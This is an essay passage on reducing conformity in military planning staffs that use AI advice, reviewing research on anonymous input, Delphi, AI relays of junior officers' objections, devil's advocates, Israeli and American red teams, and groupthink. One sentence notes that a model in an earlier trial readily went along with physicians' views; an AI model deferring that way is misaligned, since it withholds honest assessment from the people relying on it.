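In the fictional brigade, the chief of staff could get the AI's answer before the meeting and keep it sealed. The engineer speaks first, then the other officers in ascending order of rank, each starting with the judgment they wrote down. The chief of staff then reveals the AI's answer and asks each officer, in the same order, what they would change and why. The commander speaks after that. If ten officers each take two minutes per round, the two rounds last 40 minutes, which is reasonable before choosing a course of action but too long for a daily update.

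The second round matters because the last speaker may have an advantage too. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad acknowledge this possibility, but their model can't capture it. If the meeting ended when the AI's answer appeared, the staff would have no chance to object to it.

Who presents the AI's answer also matters. If the operations officer reads it out approvingly, juniors will hear it as his opinion, and disagreeing with it will mean disagreeing with him. A junior officer who had no part in preparing it could instead read it out with its sources, without adding her own recommendation.

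## Anonymous and written input

Speaking in reverse order of rank lets an engineer speak before the colonel, but he still hears her say that his plan will leave trucks stuck in the mud. If she submits the objection in writing without her name, he may not know who made it. Writing before a discussion protects independent judgment, while anonymity protects the writer from the reaction, as the secret ballot does in a court-martial. An officer who signs an estimate and files it before the meeting still has to answer for it, and one who comments anonymously after the commander has praised the AI's plan may already have been swayed.

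### How the main methods work

The nominal group technique starts with people working silently in the same room, so at first they are a group in name only. In the fictional brigade, the chief of staff might ask, "What could stop the upstream crossing from working?" Everyone writes answers for ten minutes. They then take turns reading out one item at a time, without debate, while someone copies the items onto a board. Once the lists run out, the group clarifies any unclear items, and each member privately ranks the most serious problems. The chief of staff adds up the rankings.

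Only the ranking is anonymous, since everyone hears the engineer read out her item about the mud. But she reads it when her turn comes, which takes less nerve than interrupting. A fact that only one person knows also gets its own line on the board, just like the facts everyone knows, which should help counter shared-information bias.

The Delphi method replaces the meeting with rounds of questionnaires. Researchers at RAND, a research organization that worked for the US Air Force, developed it partly for military questions. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes an early use in which seven experts estimated how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features: the group sees individual opinions without names, it gets a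 summary of each round before the next one, and its final answer is a statistic such as the median. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four rounds, in which anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's answers has to defend it or reconsider.

Suppose the eight officers planning the attack on the bridge estimate that the fuel will last 2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 days. The middle half of the estimates runs from four days to six, so the coordinator asks whoever said two or seven to explain why. The logistics officer, who said two, writes that a third of the fuel trucks are waiting for parts. The others can then lower their estimates because of the trucks, without knowing whether the person who wrote this outranks them. The coordinator can also add the AI's estimate now, marked as the AI's, because everyone has already committed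 to a number.

Dalkey found that estimates usually drew much closer together over the rounds, but this doesn't show that they became more accurate. If the logistics officer changes her answer to four to avoid the effort of arguing, the estimates also draw closer together, but the commander loses the best one.

Delphi's record on accuracy is fairly good, however. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups did better than a simple statistical combination of individual answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. They did not consistently do better than groups using other structured procedures, so a staff with no time for four questionnaires may not lose much accuracy by using a quicker one.

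In an anonymous electronic meeting, everyone types at once and the comments appear on a shared screen without names. This is much faster than Delphi, and people can reply to one another, but they also see others' comments while still working out their own.

### More criticism, but not clearly better decisions

Experiments on electronic meetings show fairly consistently that people object more when they are anonymous. Jessup, Connolly and Galegher, in *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*, found that anonymous members wrote more comments than named ones, were more critical and probing, and built more on other people's ideas. In *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, the experimenters planted a member who typed either criticism or support. Anonymous groups with a critic produced the most original solutions,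 but the average solution was no better than in other groups. Groups with named comments and a supportive member were the most satisfied.

*Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems* (Hayne, Pollard and Rice, 2003) summarizes a meta-analysis by Postmes and Lea of 1,101 people in 264 groups. Anonymity increased the number of remarks, especially critical ones, but had no significant effect on the number of ideas, the quality of decisions or people's satisfaction with them.

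Reviews of electronic meetings in general, which test the software as well as the anonymity, also found limited benefits. *An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research* (2004) covered 145 experiments that compared electronic with face-to-face groups. The most common result was no difference, and 29.2 percent of the results favored the electronic groups. *Investigating the Moderators of the Group Support Systems Use with Meta-Analysis* (Dennis and Wixom, 2001) found that people were happier with the process when generating ideas than when making a decision. Decisions were better when the software helped people decide as well as exchange information.

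It makes sense that more criticism doesn't automatically improve decisions. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, groups with an AI facilitator also brought up more facts without choosing better, because someone still has to weigh the new facts properly. But more critical remarks may still be worth having for a commander, even if experiments show no average improvement in decisions, because one of those remarks could point out an important problem, such as the mud.

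These results may also understate how much anonymity can help in a headquarters, because students in a laboratory have little to fear from one another. A captain has more to gain from anonymity when she disagrees with the colonel who writes her evaluation.

### When an AI passes on the junior's objection

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, recreated some of that fear in an experiment. They randomly assigned 96 Korean participants to 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed two business decisions by text chat: whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors toward a safe choice and the junior toward a bold one. Every message showed its writer's rank, and the junior believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect the junior's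 pay.

Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a question. In the other 12, it also did this, and the junior could send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know it was relaying messages. Because GPT-4o also posted counterarguments of its own, a relayed objection would not reveal that anyone in the group disagreed.

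The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Junior's rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Had influence on the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

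With counterarguments alone, juniors were significantly more satisfied and felt less marginalized, but did not feel safer. Some participants said in interviews that the AI had loosened up the discussion. One junior was glad not to be the only person who stood out.

The relay lowered the psychological safety of the juniors it was meant to help by 1.4 points in the researchers' statistical model (p < 0.001), and their satisfaction also fell. Juniors typed more, averaging 709 characters compared with 578 without AI, but sent about the same number of messages. The increase in typing was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Seniors' ratings hardly changed in either version.

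This was the opposite of what Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had hoped. When they described their system in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, before the experiment, they expected the relay to make juniors feel safer.

Lee and colleagues attribute the result to juniors feeling ignored when the AI relayed their views. The seniors gave the AI's messages little weight, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Nobody was hurt when they ignored a counterargument the AI had generated itself, but when they ignored a relayed message, the junior knew they had dismissed a real person's view and couldn't say so without giving up anonymity. The relay also gave juniors more to do, since they had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the AI and wait for its next turn.

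The explanation is plausible, but it comes mainly from interviews. Only 12 juniors used the relay, a single survey question measured their psychological safety, and the ranks lasted for one session. The groups went along with the seniors about 80 percent of the time. The two decisions had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of AI help leads to better choices.

Officers who rely on an AI every day might take its objections more seriously than these seniors did. A hidden relay would still be a bad fit for a headquarters that labels AI content, because relayed messages would be mislabeled. If the engineer's warning about the mud appears as an AI comment, the colonel may dismiss it as something a machine made up, not knowing that it came from someone who has stood on the riverbank.

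### A proxy that speaks

Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Say This for Me?*, tried SecondVoice, a system that relays participants' points without presenting them as the AI's own. It puts a virtual character at the table, which everyone sees through mixed-reality headsets. A participant privately chooses whether to question, challenge, agree or suggest, picks a topic, and selects one of three points that a language model has drafted. The character then waits for a pause, raises its hand and makes the point aloud. The researchers told everyone that the points came from participants and that the character would not name them.

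Sixteen students in four groups used SecondVoice for one task and an anonymous text board for another. Eight said they had used SecondVoice to make a point they didn't say aloud, compared with three for the text board. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.0625).

The character spoke 13 times, and three of its comments led to extended discussion among several people. In one case, it raised a concern about drinking water during a survival exercise, and four people started working out quantities. None of the six posts on the text board had a similar effect. Some participants said a post was easier to overlook than a voice.

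This is encouraging but very weak evidence. Even if posts were as likely as spoken points to start a discussion, all six posts would have failed to start one about 21 percent of the time. All 13 spoken points came from only five people. The two systems also differed in many ways besides the voice, including how people entered their comments, and the researchers lost the transcript of one SecondVoice session to a technical failure.

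SecondVoice shared some of the hidden relay's problems. One participant felt uncomfortable when the others dismissed a point the character had made for her. Points sometimes came after the group had moved on.

The AI also drafts the objections, which would give a headquarters another reason to worry. An officer who picks from three suggested points may never raise the one that only she could make. One participant kept asking for new suggestions, got similar ones each time and found it hard to express her own idea. If the same AI wrote the plan, its list of objections may well leave out whatever the plan overlooked. A staff could still have objections spoken anonymously, without AI suggestions, by having someone read out unsigned notes. This is cheaper than a headset, and a note read aloud is harder to skip than one on a screen.

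### The officer who knows the fuel figures

Taking a name off a comment doesn't always hide who wrote it. Hayne and colleagues had run more than 200 electronic meetings and noticed that people spent the breaks trying to work out who had said what. To test this, the researchers asked 124 business students, in 32 established groups of three to five, to discuss workplace privacy anonymously and then guess who had written each comment. Students could skip a comment if they were unsure. Of their guesses, 60 percent were right, compared with 35 percent expected by chance. Jokes were the easiest to attribute, with 68 percent of guesses correct.

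Members of larger groups were harder to identify. Hayne and Rice (1997), in *Attribution accuracy when using anonymity in group support systems*, studied seven groups that had worked together for years and found that about 12 percent of guesses about who wrote a comment were right. The groups had 13 to 26 members, so random guessing would have been right about 6 percent of the time.

A staff of eight falls between the two in size, but its comments are probably easier to trace, because staff officers know different things depending on their jobs, whereas anyone can have an opinion about workplace privacy. Suppose each of the eight submits one unsigned comment, and one reads, "We have fuel for two days, not five." Only the logistics officer has the figures. Suppose also that she would write such a comment half the time, and that each of the other seven, who could only have heard it from her,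 would write one 1 time in 50. Over many such meetings, she would write 0.5/(0.5 + 7 × 0.02), or 78 percent, of these comments. At the same rates, in a headquarters of 80 officers where ten had the fuel figures, each of those ten would write only about 8 percent of them.

Anonymity gives the least protection to members who share facts that only they know, and those are the facts a group most needs from them. A logistics officer who alone has the fuel figures could disguise herself by writing "supply may be harder than we think", but she would be leaving out the number that would change the commander's mind. An AI could reword everyone's comments to remove jokes and favorite phrases, but the fuel figures would still identify her.

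Wrong guesses about who wrote a comment also do damage. The commander may attribute it to a lieutenant who arrived last week and ignore it, or hold it against a captain who never wrote it. Hayne and colleagues think wrong guesses may be worse than right ones. The software may still record where a comment came from even when the screen shows no names. In their experiment, the researchers could tell which workstation each "anonymous" comment came from, and a network administrator in a headquarters might be able to do the same.

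### What the commander gives up

An unsigned note is hard to question. If an engineer writes that the riverbank is too soft, the commander will want to know where, how soft and who measured it, and the engineer can't answer without revealing herself. Delphi handles this by passing questions and reasons along in the next round. In a faster meeting, the chief of staff could collect the notes, knowing who wrote each one, and carry questions and answers back and forth. The notes would then be confidential rather than anonymous, and this works only if the officers trust the chief of staff not to reveal who wrote them.

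People may take less care over an unsigned note because they don't have to answer for it. One officer can also submit the same complaint four times and look like four officers. Limiting each officer to one note would prevent that, but three officers could still ask the same chatbot what is wrong with the plan and paste in its answer. The commander would then see three matching objections that came from one source.

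Anonymity also keeps people from getting credit for their ideas. A SecondVoice participant worried that somebody else might claim a good idea that the character had voiced. An officer whose unsigned warning saves the attack gets no credit for it in an evaluation, and the commander doesn't learn whose warnings to take seriously next time. Letting writers claim their notes afterward would fix some of this. Another participant in Shen and colleagues' study did something similar when he made a point through the character, watched the group take it up and then joined in under his own name.

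In a small staff of, say, eight people, members should probably sign factual reports but not judgments. The logistics officer gains little from leaving her name off a fuel report, since everyone knows it is hers. But any of the eight could think the plan is likely to fail. Before they see the AI's estimate, the chief of staff could ask each of them to write down the chance that the plan will succeed, then show the eight numbers without names. If seven are near 80 percent and one is 30, the commander can ask the whole table what would make it 30. Whoever wrote that number can then answer without revealing that it was hers.

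## Devil's advocates and red teams

If all eight officers write down a high chance of success, the commander has no outlying number to ask about. The commander can still appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan, or a red team to challenge its assumptions or argue from the enemy's side.

Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, traces the devil's advocate to Pope Sixtus V in the late sixteenth century. The Catholic Church wanted someone to look for anything discreditable about a candidate for sainthood. It dropped the traditional role in 1983, and when it considered Mother Teresa, it heard from Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had already called her a fraud. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*, has tested whether it matters if critics believe their own criticism.

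### Identical arguments, with and without the role

In Nemeth's first experiment on the question, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, and everyone initially favored less than $150,000 on a scale that ran past $525,000. Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three, but the experimenters had written them in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. In some groups the third agreed as well. In other groups the third argued for a high award, either from conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were the same in both cases.

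Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced authentic dissent, from someone who held the dissenting view, considered both sides and had the most thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases of what they had read. Those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more arguments for the low award they already favored. According to the paper's abstract, which *Is "Devil's Advocate" a bad way to improve decision making?* reproduces, authentic dissent also did more to change people's minds.

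In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether the devil's advocate had failed because nobody knew what she really thought. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member was an accomplice who typed the same scripted objections in every group. In one version she objected on her own account. In the other three, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. In one of these the participants knew that she agreed with what she was arguing, in another they knew that she disagreed, and in the third they didn't know her view.

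Participants then listed as many solutions to the problem as they could. Authentic dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. None of the three devil's advocates made a significant difference, even the one who everyone knew believed her own case.

If that last result holds in a headquarters, a chief of staff would weaken the engineer's objection to the upstream crossing by making her the devil's advocate. She is the obvious choice because she distrusts the mud, but her colleagues would think she was just doing an assigned task. It would be better to let her object in her own name and give the role, if anyone has it, to somebody else.

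Nemeth's explanation is that people can't change the mind of someone who is playing a part, so they don't engage in the same way. Role-playing also takes no courage, and people wonder whether they are wrong partly because they see a colleague willing to stand alone.

The scripts make these experiments unusually well controlled, since only the role differed. But the scripts also kept the critic from responding to what anyone wrote, and much of a good critic's job is following up on weak answers. Neither experiment tested whether people reached the right decision, since an award for pain and suffering doesn't have a right answer and a longer list of solutions isn't necessarily a better plan.

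### Where assigned critics do better

Before their experiment on choosing a pilot, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues compared real and assigned disagreement in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations into groups of three. In some groups all three members favored the same option, while others had a majority and a minority. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement was more effective than a devil's advocate at keeping groups from mainly seeking information that supported their favorite option. Part of the reason was confidence, which makes sense because people who are sure of a plan have little reason to look for evidence against it.

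Real and assigned dissent may work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action, as when a brigade sends more trucks into a ford where the first ones are stuck. Groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Escalation fell in groups whose members had disagreed at the outset and that also used a devil's advocate. The role may have given members who already had doubts a reason to keep pressing them. This suggests checking staff officers' first written judgments before appointing a critic. If the officers all agree, the critic may achieve little.

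The best result for an assigned critic comes from a murder mystery set up as a hidden profile, where each group member holds a clue that the others lack. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked. Roberto (2012) writes on his blog that the devil's advocates were told to question assumptions, probe people's reasoning and encourage the others to think differently. Their groups also had more personal conflict, which could make decisions harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues recommend the technique only for teams already used to criticizing one another's ideas constructively, and warn that it may help less when the facts everyone shares are more misleading.

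Older research on business decisions also favored devil's advocates. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of this research as finding that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. The studies usually compared devil's advocacy with unchallenged expert advice. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past studies had found an advantage over such advice for both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan. Unchallenged expert advice is fairly similar to an AI recommendation that a staff adopts without argument, so this older work may apply to AI-assisted planning better than its age suggests.

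| Experiment or review | What the assigned critic was compared with | What the researchers measured | How the assigned critic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemeth's compensation case | A genuine dissenter | Participants' own thoughts | Worse |
| Nemeth and colleagues | A genuine dissenter | Number and quality of solutions | Worse |
| *Productive conflict in group decision making* | Real disagreement in the group | One-sided search for information | Worse |
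| Waddell and colleagues | Ordinary discussion | Quality of the decision | Better |
| Schwenk's meta-analysis | No devil's advocate | Quality of judgments | Better |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the different comparisons in the second column. An assigned critic can be worse than a colleague who really disagrees but still better than no critic. The comparisons don't explain everything, though, since Nemeth's devil's advocates seem to have achieved nothing useful.

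The rest may depend on what the critic had to do. Nemeth's critics defended a fixed position, which invites people to defend theirs, while Waddell and colleagues' critics asked questions, and in a murder mystery a good question can bring out a decisive clue. A staff that appoints a critic should therefore probably have that person ask each section what it is assuming and how it knows, rather than argue for the direct attack on the bridge. The experiment closest to military planning suggests the same. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish their plans.

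Another option is to make the plan's supporters write the case against it. In an interview with Schlitz for *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that does this after deciding to buy a stock. Someone spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, then has to answer questions about them. Nemeth considers this about as close as an organization can get to authentic dissent without a dissenter, but cites no measurement of its effect. A brigade doesn't have several days, but the operations officer could spend an hour explaining on paper how the upstream crossing fails, and doing so might change the mind of the person whose opinion matters most.

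### Israel's devil's advocate office

Some organizations make criticism a permanent job. The best-known example is in Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, which failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. Its analysts had assumed that the Arab states would not attack unless they had some hope of defeating Israel. Afterwards, Aman set up an office to argue against its own assessments. Israelis call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase for the opposite view.

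*Intelligence Supervision*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, reviews a 2023 history of the office that draws on internal Aman documents. The office belongs to the organization it criticizes, and the head of Aman is its most important reader. According to the history, the office's effectiveness has depended heavily on how much the head of Aman trusted the person running it. Its work also strains relations with the analysts, who can shut it out of their discussions. Its staff cover every subject, so they tend to know less about each one than the analysts do.

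The historians also found that analysts often don't state an assessment clearly enough for anyone to attack it, or they mix several arguments together. The noncommittal AI drafts that Denzel warned about could make this worse, because they contain few definite claims for a red team to challenge. The red team could start by asking the author to write down, in one sentence each, the three or four claims that would make the plan fail if they were false.

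There is little evidence that the office has changed major decisions. Before the 2006 war in Lebanon, it correctly argued that Hezbollah had Iranian missiles that could hit ships. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security*, naval intelligence denied this, so an Israeli warship had its anti-missile system switched off. The historians argue that the office succeeds by making the analysts compete and sharpen their reasoning, whether or not its own assessments prove correct. That is a sensible aim, but it would be hard to tell if the office were failing to meet it.

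### The warnings before October 7, 2023

Before Hamas's attack from Gaza, Aman believed that Israel had deterred Hamas. In a letter written two months after the attack, the head of the devil's advocate office recalled challenging that belief four times in the weeks before the attack. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* gives the dates, citing a report by the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12. By this account, the officer sent written notes to all the senior military and political decision-makers on September 21 and 26, made the same case at an annual assessment meeting on September 26, and repeated it the next day in front of the head of Aman.

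The army's own inquiries, released in February 2025, give an account that sounds quite different. An official quoted by Lappin, in *There was no focal point on Oct. 7*, said that over the years there had been no systematic or significant effort to challenge the prevailing view, and no deep discussion of what would happen if it was wrong. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists a lack of critical internal review among the findings. Lappin's account of the inquiries doesn't mention the devil's advocate office.

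Both versions could be true, because four warnings in about a week are not a systematic challenge to a belief that had guided policy for years. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* reports that the office had shrunk to a handful of staff, so it may not have been able to mount such a challenge. But the account of the warnings comes from the officer who gave them, after the attack had proved them right.

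The officer argued in the warnings that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. That was a reason to worry, but the passages Channel 12 quoted contain nothing about where Hamas would attack or how commanders should respond.

A noncommissioned officer in Aman's signals intelligence unit did have those details. According to a review by the Combating Terrorism Center (2024), a research center at West Point, she warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched a captured plan for invading Israel. She sent further warnings over the following weeks, including one a few days before the attack. The Gaza Division even prepared a document about a large invasion and up to 250 hostages. But her superiors called the plan unrealistic, and a former head of Aman has argued that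 her warnings never reached the top. In September 2026 the army dismissed an intelligence officer of the division who had allegedly called detailed warnings imaginary (Swan, 2026, *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*).

The official critic reached senior leaders with a general argument, while an analyst with specific evidence could not get it past her superiors. If the critic's office had taken her evidence to the leadership, the warning would have been much stronger. A headquarters can create such a route with little effort by letting any officer bring a rejected objection to the red team and letting the red team take it to the commander.

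There is also a reason why readers might discount any official critic. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of an attack next month is 2 percent. If the critic's job is to write the opposite of the main assessment every month, a warning arrives whether or not an attack is coming, so the reader should still think 2 percent. Now suppose an ordinary analyst warns before 60 percent of attacks and in only 3 percent of quiet months. After a warning from that analyst, the chance is

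(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 29 percent

In this example, an official critic's objection is not evidence in itself, and only the reasons behind it can count. The head of the Israeli office apparently believed the warnings, so that officer was in much the same position as Nemeth's devil's advocate who believed her own case. An office can reduce the problem by saying when it has looked for a good counterargument and not found one, because its objections then become more informative.

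This can't be the whole explanation for what happened in 2023, because the analyst had no such title and her superiors dismissed her too. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that officers may have been reluctant to pass on her warning because an earlier one that year was about an attack that never came.

Israel National News reported that a review committee found the army had not adequately examined how it handled the captured plan. The chief of staff then appointed a retired general, Roni Numa, to lead a new panel (Fabian, *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel*, 2025). In July 2026 Numa blamed reliance on technology for the failure (Israel National News, *October 7th massacre*, 2026). Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, stresses that political leaders held the same mistaken belief and that more authoritative figures overruled dissenters,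 as had happened in 1973. A devil's advocate inside the intelligence service has little power to change a belief on which the government has based its policy.

### American red teams

The 1973 war also led US intelligence agencies to start their own devil's advocacy program, which Marchio describes as largely unknown. Later American versions differ mainly in who assigns their work.

The CIA's leadership created the Red Cell just after the attacks of September 11, 2001. This small unit writes short papers for senior officials on possibilities that the regular analysts might consider far-fetched. Because the papers are meant to provoke, a reader can find one interesting and then do nothing. Nearly all are secret, so outsiders can seldom tell whether one changed a decision.

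Congress instead put alternative analysis into law. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes how the inquiry into the 2001 attacks led to the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. Section 1017 required the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis, also called red-team analysis in the act. This protects the work from an agency head who doesn't want it. But the agencies have to do it only "as appropriate", and the section doesn't require any decision-maker to read the result.

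The US Army's red-team school, opened at Fort Leavenworth in 2004, is the closest example to red teaming in a planning staff. It trained officers to challenge plans inside their own headquarters. The commander who approves the plan therefore also assigns the red team's tasks and reads its work. This gives the team access to the commander, but a commander annoyed by its work can stop giving it tasks.

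A headquarters could learn more about its own red team than the public record shows about any of these. The commander would write down the intended decision before reading the red team's paper, and an aide would note whether anything changed afterwards. After a year, the notes would show whether the red team had altered any plans, but not whether the altered plans were better.

### An AI as the critic

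An AI system can criticize every plan, at any hour, without risking a bad performance evaluation. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested one such system with 48 people in 12 groups, using a similar setup of seniors, juniors and tasks to the team's later experiment with the hidden relay. One part of the system summarized the view forming in the chat, another wrote a counterargument after about every eight messages, and a third checked that the counterarguments weren't repetitive.

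Juniors' average rating of their psychological safety was 3.67 out of 7 without the AI and 4.08 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were significantly more satisfied with the process (4.68, up from 3.92) and the outcome (4.96, up from 4.08) with the AI. Seniors' satisfaction also rose, but by less.

As in the later experiment, nobody could tell whether the decisions improved. One senior said that the AI's comments were a useful trigger at first, but that he or she tended to ignore them later. One would expect people to start ignoring a critic that objects on a schedule. Newer models would write sharper counterarguments than GPT-4o did, but the officers would still know to expect one every eight messages.

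If authentic dissent requires belief and the courage to stand alone, a model instructed to criticize is about as far from it as a critic can be, because everyone knows that it had to object and risked nothing. Whether models have anything like beliefs is a hard question, but a staff can decide how much weight to give a model's objections without settling it, by asking whether the model would also have objected to a good plan.

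That depends partly on how the model is asked. A model asked "What is wrong with crossing upstream?" will nearly always find something, but one given the source documents and asked neutrally to choose between the two plans might choose either. Its disagreement then carries some information and is closer to authentic dissent in the sense that matters for the commander's estimate, though nobody has shown that it would stimulate officers' thinking the way Nemeth's human dissenters did.

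An AI critic is less likely to find a plan's mistakes if it is the model that wrote the plan, or one trained on much the same material. Suppose a draft plan contains ten mistakes, and the model finds and corrects six when it checks its work. If a second copy misses exactly the same mistakes, it will find none of the remaining four, and the staff will be told that the plan has no mistakes. An unrelated critic that also catches 60 percent of mistakes, independently of the first, would find two or three of the four on average. Real models vary from one run to the next, so two copies wouldn't miss all the same mistakes. Still, the earlier finding that groups of AI models differ from one another less than groups of people do is a reason to expect considerable overlap.

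A staff can test how well AI models find flaws in plans by having experienced officers plant mistakes in some old plans and checking which ones each model finds. The untouched plans matter as much as the altered ones, because a critic that reports five serious flaws in every plan is no help. Using a model from a different company is a reasonable precaution, but the test would show whether it finds different mistakes.

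The critic also needs its own access to the original documents. If it reads only the plan and the AI's summary of the patrol reports, it can find contradictions between them but not a report that the summary left out. It also shouldn't learn that the commander likes the plan, because the model in Everett and colleagues' trial readily went along with the physicians. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversational agents criticized AI output effectively but had trouble countering a group's prevailing opinion. If that holds for planning, an AI critic will be most useful before the staff have come to support the AI's plan.

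An officer can also adopt an AI's objection as their own. The chief of staff could give officers the AI's list of criticisms after they have filed their own judgments, and ask each of them to discard any they find unconvincing. Suppose the list includes the condition of the riverbed, and the engineer inspects it and comes back worried. She can then tell the commander that the AI raised the point and that, after her inspection, she agrees with it.

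## Multiple advocacy and other remedies for groupthink

Devil's advocates and red teams usually challenge a plan that the rest of the staff already like. In 1972, two scholars tried to address the problem before a staff settled on a plan. The psychologist Irving Janis tried to explain how capable advisers come to agree on a bad plan. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) proposed a process in which advisers argue for different plans before the leader chooses. Both worked mainly from the decisions of American presidents, so their evidence comes from a level far above a brigade.

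### Janis's theory

Groupthink, in Janis's sense, occurs when members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop judging alternatives realistically. His best-known example is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961, President Kennedy and his advisers sent about 1,400 Cuban exiles to invade Cuba under a CIA plan, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days. Janis contrasted this with the missile crisis of October 1962, when many of the same advisers weighed several responses to the Soviet missiles in Cuba and settled on a naval blockade. Since the people had hardly changed, Janis thought the way they worked had made the difference.

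*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews groupthink theory and its tests. Janis began with four conditions that make groupthink likely: a cohesive group, isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a favorite option, and no methodical procedure for deciding. He later added three more: members who think alike, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem. Apart from low self-esteem and the lack of procedure, these conditions describe many field headquarters fairly well.

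Janis also listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think that the group can't fail and that its cause is moral. They explain away warnings and see the enemy as stupid or too evil to negotiate with. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and pressure anyone who objects. Some act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

Janis recommended that the leader hold back any preference at the outset and ask every member to raise doubts. Separate groups should work on the same problem under different leaders. Members should discuss the plan with trusted colleagues outside the group, and outside experts should challenge it. Janis also recommended a devil's advocate at each meeting, time set aside to study the rival's warning signals, and a "second-chance" meeting where people air remaining doubts after a tentative decision. Kennedy did some of this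 in 1962. He stayed away from some meetings, and his advisers split into groups that wrote up rival options and criticized each other's papers.

### What the tests found

Janis considered cohesion the most important condition for groupthink, but it has the least support in tests of the theory. Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies and found little or no support for its predicted effect. In one of them, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A separate meta-analysis found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though there were signs of harm in large groups held together by personal liking.

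The evidence on leaders is much better. Several experiments found that groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer solutions. In Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, groups whose leaders announced a preferred solution early tended to accept it, although members privately agreed with it less. A commander who praises an AI's plan at the start of a meeting might get the same result.

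Philip Tetlock and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of the historical cases in 1992. For each published history of ten decisions, they sorted a fixed set of statements by how well each statement matched the history's account of the group. They then compared the results with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful decision-making. The results agreed with Janis's classification of all seven of his cases. Faulty structure and procedure were strongly linked to groupthink, but cohesion and stressful situations were not.

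This is weaker support than it sounds, because the historians knew how each decision had turned out. The test shows that Janis read the histories much as others do, but the histories could be wrong. In the same test, the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 did not fit the groupthink pattern. Good procedure can still end in disaster, although a study Janis coauthored of 19 international crises found worse outcomes where the process had more defects.

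Clark McCauley objected to Janis's reading of the missile crisis. He argued that Kennedy's group agreed almost at once that it needed a tough military response, which looks like groupthink, and only then deliberated carefully about which one. A staff can do the same if it spends five minutes deciding whether to cross a river and then carefully compares three ways to cross it. The crisis is also a weaker model of open debate than it seems, because Kennedy settled a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey with a handful of advisers, without telling the rest of the group.

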